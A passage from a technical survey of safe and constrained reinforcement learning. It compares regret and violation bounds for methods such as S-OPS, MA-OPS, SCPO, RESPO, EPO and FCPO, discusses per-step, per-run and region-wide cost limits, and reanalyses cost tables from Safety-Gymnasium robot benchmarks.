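CSTRL assumes that the rewards follow fixed distributions. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let an adversary choose new rewards before each episode, while the costs still come from a fixed distribution. They compare the program with the single compliant policy that would have earned the most reward over all episodes.

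An existing method called S-OPS solves this problem with the same coin flip as CSTRL. Its original analysis gave a total reward loss of order $\sqrt{T}/\zeta^2$ for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve this to $\sqrt{T}/\zeta$ without changing the method. They rearrange the mixing rule as

$$\psi\,\zeta \le (1-\psi)\,e,$$

where $e$ is the candidate's largest excess according to the pessimistic estimates. Frequent use of the safe policy means that the program rarely runs the candidate, so errors about the candidate also carry less weight. The original analysis added up these errors without the factor $1-\psi$.

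A known policy may have a margin of 0.01 even though another policy could reach 0.5. Zuo and Stradi's new method, MA-OPS, first looks for a safe policy with a larger margin. It flips the same coin during this search, so the limits hold in every episode. The search stops when the guaranteed margin is at least half of an optimistic estimate of $\zeta_{\max}$, and S-OPS then continues with the better safe policy. The total reward loss is of order

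$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\zeta_{\max}} + \frac{1}{\zeta\,\zeta_{\max}}.$$

With margins of 0.01 and 0.5, a million episodes, and all other factors set to 1, this bound is 2,000 + 200 = 2,200, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS alone.

The table compares the methods by the largest term in each method's bound, written as an average loss per episode. It leaves out logarithms and the size of the problem. For CSTRL, the loss is that of the returned policy.

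| Method | Rewards | Constraints | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Fixed distribution | One | $1/(\zeta\sqrt{T})$ |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed | One | $1/(\zeta\sqrt{T})$ |
| CSTRL | Several, fixed distributions | Many | $1/(\zeta^2\sqrt{T})$ |
| S-OPS, new analysis | Change between episodes | Many | $1/(\zeta\sqrt{T})$ |
| MA-OPS | Change between episodes | Many | $1/(\zeta_{\max}\sqrt{T})$ |

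Zuo and Stradi also prove that no method that complies in every episode can improve on MA-OPS in its dependence on $T$ and the two margins, apart from logarithmic factors. Their argument for the term $1/(\zeta\,\zeta_{\max})$ uses two actions with high rewards. One has a margin of $\zeta_{\max}$ and the other breaks the limit, but the program has no information at the start about which is which. A policy that is safe in both cases can give these actions a total probability of only about $\zeta/\zeta_{\max}$. Each trial provides information of order $\zeta_{\max}^2$, so an average episode provides about $\zeta\,\zeta_{\max}$. The program therefore has to keep the probability of these actions this low for about $1/(\zeta\,\zeta_{\max})$ episodes, so a small initial margin makes safe learning slow.

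### What "safe" means in these theorems

The theorems limit expected costs, so a compliant policy can still have very bad runs. The expected cost is also averaged over the coin flip. In CSTRL's first episode, the robot in the example has a one-in-eight chance of following a random policy that could cost 10, when the limit is 3. The episode counts as safe under the theorem even if the robot follows that policy. If the program had to find its own safe policy, that policy is itself a mixture of policies, and individual policies in it may break the limits.

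One can instead judge each episode by the policy the coin selects. The expected violation is then at most $(1-\psi)\,e$, which is zero only when the program no longer needs the safe policy. For S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi show that these amounts add up to order $\sqrt{T}$ over training, the same rate as the strong total of the linear-programming methods of Efroni and colleagues, which don't start from a safe policy. OptPess-LP avoids this violation because each policy it runs meets the limit without a coin flip.

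A larger margin doesn't remove the problem. In the repair example, the robot spends 80% of its runs following a policy that misses its thresholds by up to 0.02, and a larger $\zeta$ would increase that share. Mixing suits quantities that add up over many runs, such as energy use or wear. It works poorly when each run affects a different person, because one person's safe run doesn't protect another.

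It also fails when the limit is zero. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) defines safety more strictly, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe state and a required total of zero. No policy can have a total cost below zero, so $\zeta = 0$, and the repair formula gives $p = 1$ for any violation, which means the robot could never try a policy that might be unsafe. The paper's method avoids exploration by learning from recorded safe behaviour and a description of the constraint.

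The guarantees also hold only with probability $1-\delta$. As in planning from a sampled model, making $\delta$ very small requires little extra data, but it protects only against bad luck in sampling. If the warehouse floor becomes more slippery during training, the program can go wrong by relying on old data, however small $\delta$ is.

The designer must also supply correct information. Suppose the safe controller in the CSTRL example costs 2.5 instead of 2. If the random policy costs 10, the first episode has an expected cost of $\tfrac78 \times 2.5 + \tfrac18 \times 10 \approx 3.44$, above the limit of 3. Running the controller first and measuring its cost would probably reveal this error.

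More data can't correct a cost function that leaves out a kind of harm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) studies programs that infer the constraint from examples of good behaviour. In four test environments, its method reduced the violation compared with an earlier method, for example from 0.174 to 0.042 in Obstacle and from 0.209 to 0.093 in Zigzag, but didn't reach zero in any of them. A program that explored without violating such an inferred constraint could still break the real one in every episode.

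## Requirements at every step and infinite families of requirements

A limit on the expected total cost of a run can allow far too much cost at a single step. Suppose the warehouse robot may press on a shelf with a force of at most 0.6, on a scale where 1 breaks the shelf. One hard push can do damage that a long series of gentle contacts does not. The designer therefore needs a limit at every step, and the largest violation becomes a maximum over steps as well as constraints. Also taking the maximum over runs, starting states or the points of a region makes the measure stricter.

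### Largest expected cost and expected largest cost

Let $C_t$ be the cost at step $t$ of a run with $H$ steps. Then

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_t \mathbb{E}[C_t] \;\le\; \max_t \mathbb{E}[C_t] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_t C_t\big] \;\le\; \max_{\text{runs}}\, \max_t C_t.$$

An average never exceeds the largest of its terms, which gives the first and last inequalities. The middle one holds because the largest cost in a run is at least the cost at any step, so its expectation is at least $\mathbb{E}[C_t]$ for every $t$.

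Four policies with two-step runs show that all of these quantities can differ.

| Policy | Average cost per step | Largest expected cost at a step | Expected largest cost in a run | Largest cost in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force 0.5 at both steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Force 1, then 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force 1 at a random step, 0 at the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Force 1 at both steps in half of the runs, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

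The policy that pushes hard at a random step breaks a shelf in every run. Its expected force is 0.5 at each step, so it meets a limit of 0.6 on the expected cost per step. Its expected largest cost is 1, which exceeds the same limit by 0.4. If the policy made one hard push at a random moment in a run of 100 steps, the expected cost per step would be 0.01 and the expected largest cost would still be 1.

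### State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization

Zhao and colleagues begin with a limit $w$ on the expected cost at every step. Each step adds its own constraint, which makes long runs hard to handle, so their method (SCPO) limits the expected largest cost in a run instead. They present this as a rewriting of the original problem, but it is stricter, since the random-push policy satisfies the per-step limit but not the new one. The two are equivalent when the limit is zero, as in their experiments, and costs are never negative, because both then require every cost in a run to be zero with probability one.

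A maximum is awkward for standard methods, which work with sums. SCPO therefore adds the largest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state, and charges only the increase at each step:

$$D_t = \max\{C_t - M_t,\, 0\}.$$

If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, the largest cost in the run. Zhao and colleagues call this model a maximum Markov decision process. It does not discount the increases, because a discounted sum would not equal the maximum.

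Write $J_D(\pi)$ for the expected largest cost. SCPO changes the policy in small steps, and before each step it bounds the new policy's $J_D$ using data from the old one:

$$J_D(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J_D(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \text{estimated change} + 2H\kappa\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

The estimated change assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The last term covers the error this assumption causes. $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and $\kappa$ is the largest effect, over all states, that the new policy's choice of next action can have on the expected final maximum. If the program solves each update exactly, the right-hand side stays at or below $w$, so the new policy meets the limit.

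For runs of 100 steps and $\delta = 0.02$, the last term is $20\kappa$, so keeping it below 0.01 requires $\kappa$ below 0.0005. The bound was fairly tight in the one training run that Zhao and colleagues examined. It stayed about 0.001 above the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, except early in training, when the two overlapped. In practice, the program uses samples and approximations, and it sometimes finds no update that satisfies the inequality. It then makes a recovery update that only lowers the cost.

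Learning the increases is also difficult because they are all zero once the worst moment of a run has passed, so the neural network's training data are mostly zeros. Zhao and colleagues discard some of the zeros, which improved both reward and safety in a test with a simulated drone.

The guarantee still applies to an expectation over runs. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and each safe step has a cost of 0, the expected largest cost equals the probability that a run contains an unsafe step. The robot that gets stuck against a shelf in 1% of its shifts therefore scores 0.01 instead of 1. But when costs vary in size, the average can still be low even if rare runs are severe, as it was with the cost of damaged goods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible after deployment and leave a bound on the largest possible cost to future work.

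### Limits that hold in every run

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit that requires $c(s) \le b$ in every state the policy has any chance of reaching. Mixing in a safer policy can't repair a violation, because the mixture can still reach every state that the violating policy can reach.

Multiplier methods can also fail. The duality argument for ordinary CMDPs relies on values that are linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, and taking a maximum breaks this linearity. There can be a gap between the highest reward a compliant policy can achieve and the value that the best multipliers give, even in a problem with two states and a policy strictly within the limit.

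Their algorithm doesn't measure the worst state directly. For runs of fixed length, it computes

$$V(s) = \max\big\{c(s),\; \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the cost is 0.5 now and will be 1 or 0 at the next and last step, with equal probability. The formula gives $\max\{0.5, 0.5\} = 0.5$. The expected largest cost is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and the largest possible cost is 1. The formula equals the largest cost when nothing is random. If each state costs either 0 or 1, it gives the probability of ever reaching a cost of 1.

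To avoid multipliers, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues minimise a different objective. Let $\ell(\pi)$ be the discounted total of minus the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The program minimises

$$\max\big\{\ell(\pi)/\beta,\; V(\pi) - b\big\}, \qquad \beta \ge \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

A compliant policy's first term is at most $\epsilon$ and its second is at most zero, so it scores at most $\epsilon$. The minimiser scores no higher, so it exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. It also earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy, because its $\ell/\beta$ cannot exceed that policy's score. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\beta$ must be at least 2,000. Both terms apply to the worst model in a set around the simulator. The bound applies to $V$, so in a random environment single runs can still exceed the limit by much more than $\epsilon$.

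As with limits on whole episodes, a program that starts with no information can't avoid every violation. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, therefore add up the positive excess at every step of every training episode. This total is stricter than the strong total, which lets a step below the limit offset one above it within the same episode. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, their penalty never falls when the policy is safe, and it applies only to actions estimated to exceed the limit. The program tries uncertain actions early to learn quickly which ones are unsafe. The total excess grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and they prove that no method without prior knowledge can make it grow more slowly.

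### States from which a violation is avoidable

A forklift driving at full speed towards a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it may already be too close to brake in time. Reachability methods identify the states from which a policy can avoid ever committing a violation. Ganai and colleagues call a state safe if there is no violation now. A state belongs to a policy's feasible set if the policy never reaches a violation from there. If the forklift can no longer avoid the wall, its state is safe but lies outside every policy's feasible set.

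Inside the feasible set of the safest policy, RESPO maximises reward subject to no future violation. Outside that set, it minimises the discounted sum of future violations. The constraint applies separately to each feasible starting state, so it adds a maximum over states. If a robot always crashes from one starting position and begins 1% of its shifts there, its average collision probability may be only 0.01, but the maximum over starting states is 1.

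An earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning, minimises the largest future violation outside the feasible set. Ganai and colleagues object that this allows any number of smaller violations. Suppose a forklift exceeds its speed limit by 0.5. It could slow to the limit at the next step, or it could stay 0.4 above the limit forever. The largest violation is 0.5 either way, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sums are 0.5 and $0.5 + 0.4 \times 9 = 4.1$, so minimising the sum favours slowing to the limit. The maximum is also a weak training signal, because it improves only when the largest violation shrinks.

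When nothing is random, RESPO's best policy provably returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. For example, if returning incurs a single penalty of 1 and staying outside incurs a penalty of 0.4 at every step, returning gives the smaller discounted sum only when $0.4/(1-\gamma) > 1$, or $\gamma > 0.6$.

In a random environment, even the safest policy may have some chance of a violation from most states, so few states are strictly feasible. Instead of classifying each state as feasible or not, RESPO uses the probability $\phi^*(s)$ that the safest policy ever reaches a violation from state $s$. It gives weight $1 - \phi^*(s)$ to reward and $\phi^*(s)$ to reducing violations. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) require the limit to hold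 at every step, but both assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state, which excludes random gusts of wind, for example.

### A requirement at every point of a region

A ship may have to keep its pollution below a limit at every point of the sea. The number of constraints is then infinite. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each point $y$ of a region $Y$ an expected total cost $J_y(\pi)$ and a limit $u_y$. The largest violation becomes

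$$\mathrm{Viol}(\pi) = \sup_{y \in Y} \max\{0,\; J_y(\pi) - u_y\}.$$

The supremum of the excesses is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. An infinite list such as 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, ... has no largest entry, but its supremum is 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that $Y$ is closed and bounded and that the excess varies continuously, so the excess reaches its supremum at some point in $Y$.

Exchange Policy Optimization (EPO) works with a short list of points:

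1. The program finds the best policy that meets the limits at the points on the list.
2. It searches the whole region for a point where this policy exceeds the limit by more than a tolerance $\eta$.
3. If it finds none, it stops and returns the policy. Otherwise it adds the point to the list and finds the best policy again.
4. It deletes every point whose Lagrange multiplier is zero, and returns to step 2.

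The final policy's largest violation is at most $\eta$, because the program stops only when no point exceeds its limit by more than $\eta$. Its reward is at least that of the best fully compliant policy, because it is the best policy under only some of the constraints. If the set of nearly compliant policies is bounded, its reward approaches that of the best fully compliant policy as $\eta$ shrinks to zero.

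The number of rounds is at most

$$\frac{2L^2}{\mu\eta^2}\,(J_{\max} - J^*),$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the best reward without constraints and $J^*$ the best compliant reward. A new point on the list had an excess above $\eta$ and must now have none. If a constraint value changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the policy's parameters, the parameters must move by more than $\eta/L$. The curvature $\mu$ of the weighted objective then makes the reward fall by more than $\mu\eta^2/(2L^2)$, and the reward can fall by at most $J_{\max} - J^*$ in total. With $L$, $\mu$ and the reward difference all equal to 1 and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound is 20,000 rounds.

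The proof assumes that the program solves every finite problem exactly and that each new solution lies near the previous one. Zhang and colleagues justify the second assumption by noting that common training methods keep updates small. But a new constraint may move the best policy too far for a small update to reach. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the experiments, because the program runs only five inner training iterations before searching for violations again.

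### Finding the violated point

The guarantee also depends on the search. In each round, EPO can use any point with an excess above $\eta$, not just the worst one. But before it stops, it must establish that no such point exists, which is as hard as bounding the maximum over the whole region.

In practice, the program estimates the excess on successively finer grids, with 8, 16, 24 and finally 32 points per dimension. If the largest excess on a grid lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, the program also searches around the point where it occurs. This search can miss a narrow peak between grid points. If the excess changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, and every point in the region is within $r$ of a grid point, then the largest excess in the region is at most $\Lambda r$ above the largest on the grid.

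For a unit square with 32 points per side, $r$ is about 0.023, so $\Lambda$ must be below about 0.44 to limit the unseen excess to 0.01. In the ship experiment, the pollution from one step can change by up to 15 per unit of distance near the ship, but it changes much more slowly farther away, where pollution is low. A designer who wants a certificate would therefore need a bound on the slope in each part of the region, plus a margin for errors in the estimated costs. The grid also grows with dimension, from 1,024 points in two dimensions to more than a million in four.

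Zhang and colleagues tested EPO on two simulated tasks with 20 random seeds each. In one, a ship had to cross a square with an ecological reserve in the middle. In the other, an aircraft had to spray enough pesticide at every point of a field. They compared EPO with CRPO, an existing method that enforces the limits on a fixed grid. CRPO still violated some limits with 2,500 grid points in the ship task and 10,000 in the spraying task. EPO's reported violations fell to zero, and its list of points rarely exceeded ten in the ship task and about five in the spraying task.

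The EPO paper attributes CRPO's remaining violations to the points between its grid points. But EPO also uses a different training method for its finite problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid. Running EPO's inner method on the fixed grids would separate the two effects.

The constraint at each point is still an average over runs. A ship that chooses at random among many routes could pollute every point only slightly on average, yet pollute some point heavily on every trip. The random push in the two-step example has the same effect across steps rather than places.

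### Why exact compliance can be hard to compute

So far, the reasons for accepting a small violation have all come from limited data or imperfect training. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that exact compliance can be hard even when the environment is fully known. They study anytime constraints, which require the accumulated cost to stay within a budget at every step of every run. Fuel is an example, because a car that runs out during a trip stops even if its average fuel use across trips is within budget.

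A policy for such a constraint has to track how much of the resource has been used. Suppose a robot has one unit of charge, its first job uses 0 or 1 unit with equal probability, and a valuable second job needs 1 unit. A policy that depends only on the robot's location must always refuse the second job, whereas one that also tracks the charge used can accept it half of the time.

The planning problem is hard because it includes classic combinatorial problems as special cases. Suppose a robot has two batteries with 100 units each and a set of jobs that need 200 units in total, and each job must run on a single battery. If the limits apply to expected use, the robot can toss a coin for each job, and each battery will supply 100 units on average. If the limits must hold in every run, the planner has to split the jobs into two groups of exactly 100 units. This is the partition problem, which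 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that with two anytime constraints, even finding a compliant policy is NP-hard, whatever its reward. With one constraint, finding the best compliant policy is already as hard as the knapsack problem.

A small tolerance makes the puzzle much easier. With 50 jobs and a tolerance of 5 units per battery, the program can round each job's use down to a multiple of 0.1, because the total rounding error per battery is at most $50 \times 0.1 = 5$ units. The program then has to track only about 1,000 possible totals per battery, while the exact problem can have up to $2^{50}$ combinations of jobs. Rounding down never rules out a compliant plan, so the best plan the program finds is worth at least as much as the best compliant one.

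McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extends this idea to several types of constraint, which a designer can combine:

- An expectation constraint limits the average total cost. The returned policy may exceed the budget $B$ by $\epsilon$.
- An almost-sure constraint limits the total in every run that has a positive probability. The total may again reach $B + \epsilon$.
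- A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding $B$ to $\delta$. The policy may exceed $B + \epsilon$ with probability up to $\delta + \epsilon$.

The result also covers the anytime versions, which apply the same limits at every step. In a chance constraint, the tolerance $\epsilon$ increases both the budget and the permitted failure probability $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the permitted failure probability triples to 0.03.

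The algorithm gives each state a budget for the remaining cost. When it chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state, so that the immediate cost plus the combined future budgets fits within the current budget. It combines the future budgets by taking their probability-weighted sum for an expectation constraint and their maximum for an almost-sure constraint. Choosing all these budgets at once is again a knapsack problem, so the algorithm considers one next state at a time and rounds each partial total.

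For problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, the returned policy earns at least the best compliant reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\epsilon$. The costs must not be too large relative to the problem's size, because an additive tolerance means little if costs can be rescaled arbitrarily. A second version covers continuous states in a bounded range, if rewards, costs and transition probabilities change only gradually with the state. Its policy may also earn up to $\epsilon$ less than the best compliant reward, and it covers expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) had already given an approximation for policies that don't randomise, but it handled only one constraint and no chance constraints.

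Polynomial time can still be very long. With $m$ constraints and costs between 0 and 1, the 2025 bound on the running time grows as

$$\frac{H^{6m+1}\,S^{4m+2}\,A}{\epsilon^{3m}}.$$

For 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions, one constraint and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, ignoring constant factors. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 8 with one constraint and by 512 with three. McMahan also proves that if the number of constraints grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, finding even an $\epsilon$-feasible policy is NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$. Expectation constraints are the exception if the policy may randomise, because linear programming then finds an exactly compliant policy in polynomial time, however many constraints there are.

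## Robot simulation benchmarks and the costs they report

Researchers usually test training methods on simulated robots, where a collision harms nobody. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), focuses on safety during training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moved the tasks to a current version of the physics simulator and added robots, tasks and a library of 16 training methods.

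### How a simulated robot incurs a cost

In the navigation tasks, a small robot drives to a series of targets (Goal), pushes a box to them (Push), presses highlighted buttons (Button) or follows a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area (Circle). It incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard, hits a pillar, touches a fragile vase or crosses the boundary. The velocity tasks reward simulated animals and humanoids for moving fast, and assign a cost when they exceed a speed limit.

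*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of an episode as the number of steps in which the robot violates the constraint. The usual limit is a mean cost of 25 per episode.

The formal model in Safety-Gymnasium allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. Safety Gym's software reports a separate cost for each type of obstacle and an overall cost, according to documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms. The results tables discussed here give only one cost per task, so a policy's largest violation is the amount by which its mean cost exceeds the limit.

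One cost can still combine several requirements. In a robot hand task called Safety Finger, the cost of a step is 1 if any of three finger joints is outside its permitted range. If each joint is out of range for 20 steps, and no two are out of range at the same time, the total cost is 60. This exceeds a limit of 25, although each joint would meet that limit on its own. The combined limit is therefore stricter than three separate limits of the same size, but the total doesn't show which joint caused the problem.

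### What the tables average

Ji and colleagues divide each mean cost by the limit, which is 25 per episode. A value of 1.63 therefore means a cost of 40.75 per episode, which exceeds the limit by 15.75, or 0.63 of the limit. Each value is an average over ten evaluations and several random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, so different seeds produce different policies.

One benchmark paper reports that all the constrained methods keep their average cost within the limit on velocity tasks. For TRPO-Lag, a multiplier method, the six costs, each divided by the limit, are 0.15, 1.01, 0.71, 2.38, 0.84 and 0.77. Their average is 0.98, but the 2.38 is for the humanoid, whose cost of 59.5 per episode is more than twice the limit.

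Another of their scores divides the average reward over ten tasks by the average cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method from 2017, exceeds the limit by 10 to 75% in all four navigation tasks, but its average cost over the ten tasks is only 0.90 of the limit because it stays below the limit in the six velocity tasks. Needless caution also raises this score, since halving an average cost that is already within the limit doubles the score if the reward stays the same.

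Averaging over seeds has a similar effect. Suppose three seeds produce policies with mean costs of 10, 15 and 50. The average of 25 meets the limit, but the third policy exceeds it by 25. The average describes a mixture of the three policies, whereas an engineer would normally deploy only one.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses five seeds and reports the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values. This makes comparisons less sensitive to one unusual training run. But because one seed in five is less than a quarter of the data, the interquartile mean can also exclude a single very unsafe policy. With costs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 90, the ordinary mean is 35.2 and the interquartile mean is about 22.

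Some papers also report a cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. It measures harm during learning, but safe episodes offset unsafe ones, as in the weak total. It also doesn't show whether the final policy complies.

### Feasible constraint policy optimisation

CPO looks for a better policy close to the current one and within the limits. If the current policy violates a limit by a lot, no such policy may exist nearby. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

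$$\sigma \sum_k \max\{0, J_k(\pi) - b_k\}.$$

A policy $\pi$ has expected cost $J_k(\pi)$ on constraint $k$, and the limit on that cost is $b_k$. FCPO can score every policy, whether or not it meets the limits. If the penalty weight $\sigma$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, the penalty doesn't change the best solution. FCPO still keeps each update small, and splits it into three simpler calculations.

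Small updates don't rule out a violation. Even if a new policy seems to comply according to data from the old one, the proven bound allows its true cost to exceed the limit by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the update, and $\delta$ is the largest effect that the new policy's choice of next action can have on the expected cost in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the excess can reach $1{,}980\,\delta$, or about 20 when $\delta$ is 0.01.

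Sun and colleagues compare FCPO with CPO and three other methods. FOCOPS is related to CPO but needs less computation, CPPOPID damps the oscillation of a multiplier method, and P3O uses a penalty without FCPO's other safeguards. They trained each policy with one seed and tested it with ten others, so the results capture variation between test runs but not between training runs.

The table below was calculated for this report from their published mean costs. It shows how much each cost exceeds 25, followed by three summary figures.

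| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | CPPOPID | P3O | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 0 | 59.12 | 21.91 | 0 | 0 |
| CarCircle | 39.67 | 67.09 | 10.03 | 39.67 | 0 |
| PointGoal | 1.45 | 4.28 | 3.62 | 2.94 | 4.80 |
| CarGoal | 5.33 | 5.83 | 0 | 0 | 6.36 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 4.97 | 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0 | 17.92 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 0 | 0 | 11.50 | 260.78 | 0 |
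| **Mean cost over tasks** | 24.82 | 37.04 | 28.37 | 59.12 | 17.32 |
| **Largest excess** | 39.67 | 67.09 | 21.91 | 260.78 | 6.36 |
| **Largest excess divided by 25** | 1.59 | 2.68 | 0.88 | 10.43 | 0.25 |

Each task has its own policy, so the largest excess across tasks is a score for the training method. FCPO did best on both measures and earned the highest reward in all eight tasks. But in the two Goal tasks, where it exceeded the limit, its mean cost was the highest of the five methods.

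CPO ranks second by mean cost and just meets the limit on average, although it exceeds the limit in half of the tasks. CPPOPID ranks above CPO by largest excess, but only because of a doubtful entry for CPO on CarCircle. CPO and P3O have identical rewards, costs and standard deviations on that task in the published table, which may be a copying error. Without CarCircle, CPO's largest excess would be 5.33, and it would rank above CPPOPID on both measures.

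The standard deviations also imply that some episodes had very high costs. On PointCircle, CPO has a mean cost of 15.02 and a standard deviation of 59.23. If costs lie between 0 and $c$ and have mean $m$, their variance is at most $m(c-m)$. At least one test episode must therefore have had a cost above 230, more than nine times the limit, even though the policy's violation is zero.

### Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation

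An ordinary multiplier method reacts late because the multiplier has to grow before it changes the policy much. CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adds an immediate correction whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Let $g$ be the excess and $\|\nabla g\|$ be how steeply $g$ changes with the policy's parameters. In a straight-line approximation, the shortest step back to the limit has length $g/\|\nabla g\|$. An excess of 5 needs a step of 0.5 if the steepness is 10, but a step of 5 if the steepness is 1.

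The method therefore replaces the multiplier $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha \max\{0, g\}}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The designer chooses $\alpha$, the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. The correction is zero when the policy complies, so it doesn't change the solution of the original problem.

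In nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CSPO's interquartile mean cost was between 4.8 and 24.5, within the limit of 25. CSPO did not always get the highest reward. On HalfCheetah it got 2,008, while C-TRPO, a trust-region method like CPO, got 2,749 and also stayed within the limit.

C-TRPO's results show a change in ranking that doesn't involve a doubtful entry. The figures below were again calculated for this report from the published costs.

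| Method | Mean cost over nine tasks | Largest excess | Largest excess divided by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 18.38 | 0 | 0 |
| C-TRPO | 22.86 | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| PPO-Lag | 25.13 | 5.5 | 0.22 |

C-TRPO has a lower mean cost than PPO-Lag, a standard multiplier method, because its costs of 15 to 18 in four locomotion tasks offset its cost of 34.8 on CarButton. C-TRPO exceeds the limit in three tasks and PPO-Lag in four, but PPO-Lag's largest excess, 5.5 on Swimmer, is smaller than C-TRPO's.

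Belouadah and colleagues also measure how often the cost exceeds the limit after the first 30% of training, and how many epochs (rounds of training) it takes to return. CSPO recovered more slowly where the constraint was steep, averaging 6.17 epochs on Humanoid compared with 2.33 in flat regions. These measures do not account for the size of the excess, so an epoch with a cost of 25.1 counts the same as one with a cost of 250.

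### Why safer policies can be harder to improve

Yang and colleagues set the cost limit to zero. Their program learns a feasibility function, which estimates how soon a policy will violate the constraint from a given state $x$:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^N],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. The function is 1 if the state already violates the constraint and 0 if the policy never will. The program maximises reward where its estimate of $F$ is low, and tries to reduce the estimate elsewhere.

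As the policy improves, it produces fewer violations for the program to learn from. The estimates can then become less accurate and lead the program back to unsafe behaviour. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox. They prove that, with $K$ sampled runs, the expected relative error is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}},$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. Under further assumptions, a safer policy has a larger $\sigma_N$, and so a larger error bound.

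They illustrate this with a random walk. Suppose a violation is ten steps away, and each step moves the robot one unit closer with probability $p$ and one unit further away otherwise. With $p = 0.9$, the violation takes 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With the safer $p = 0.6$, it takes 50 steps, with a standard deviation of 35. (The paper multiplies the variance for one unit of distance by the square of the distance, but independent stages require the distance itself, which these figures use.)

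For 100 runs and $\gamma = 0.97$, the error bound rises from about 2% to 520%, while the actual average error in this example rises only from about 0.6% to 5%.

The theorem's growing upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself always grows. The proof also assumes that, from every state where a violation is possible, one eventually happens after a finite average time. This excludes a state from which the robot crashes with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays safe forever.

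Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) addresses the shortage of violations by training a second policy to cause them. When FDPI classifies more than 95% of recent states as feasible, the second policy collects half of the new data. FDPI reweights these data to match the first policy's behaviour and keeps the two policies similar so that the weights don't become too small.

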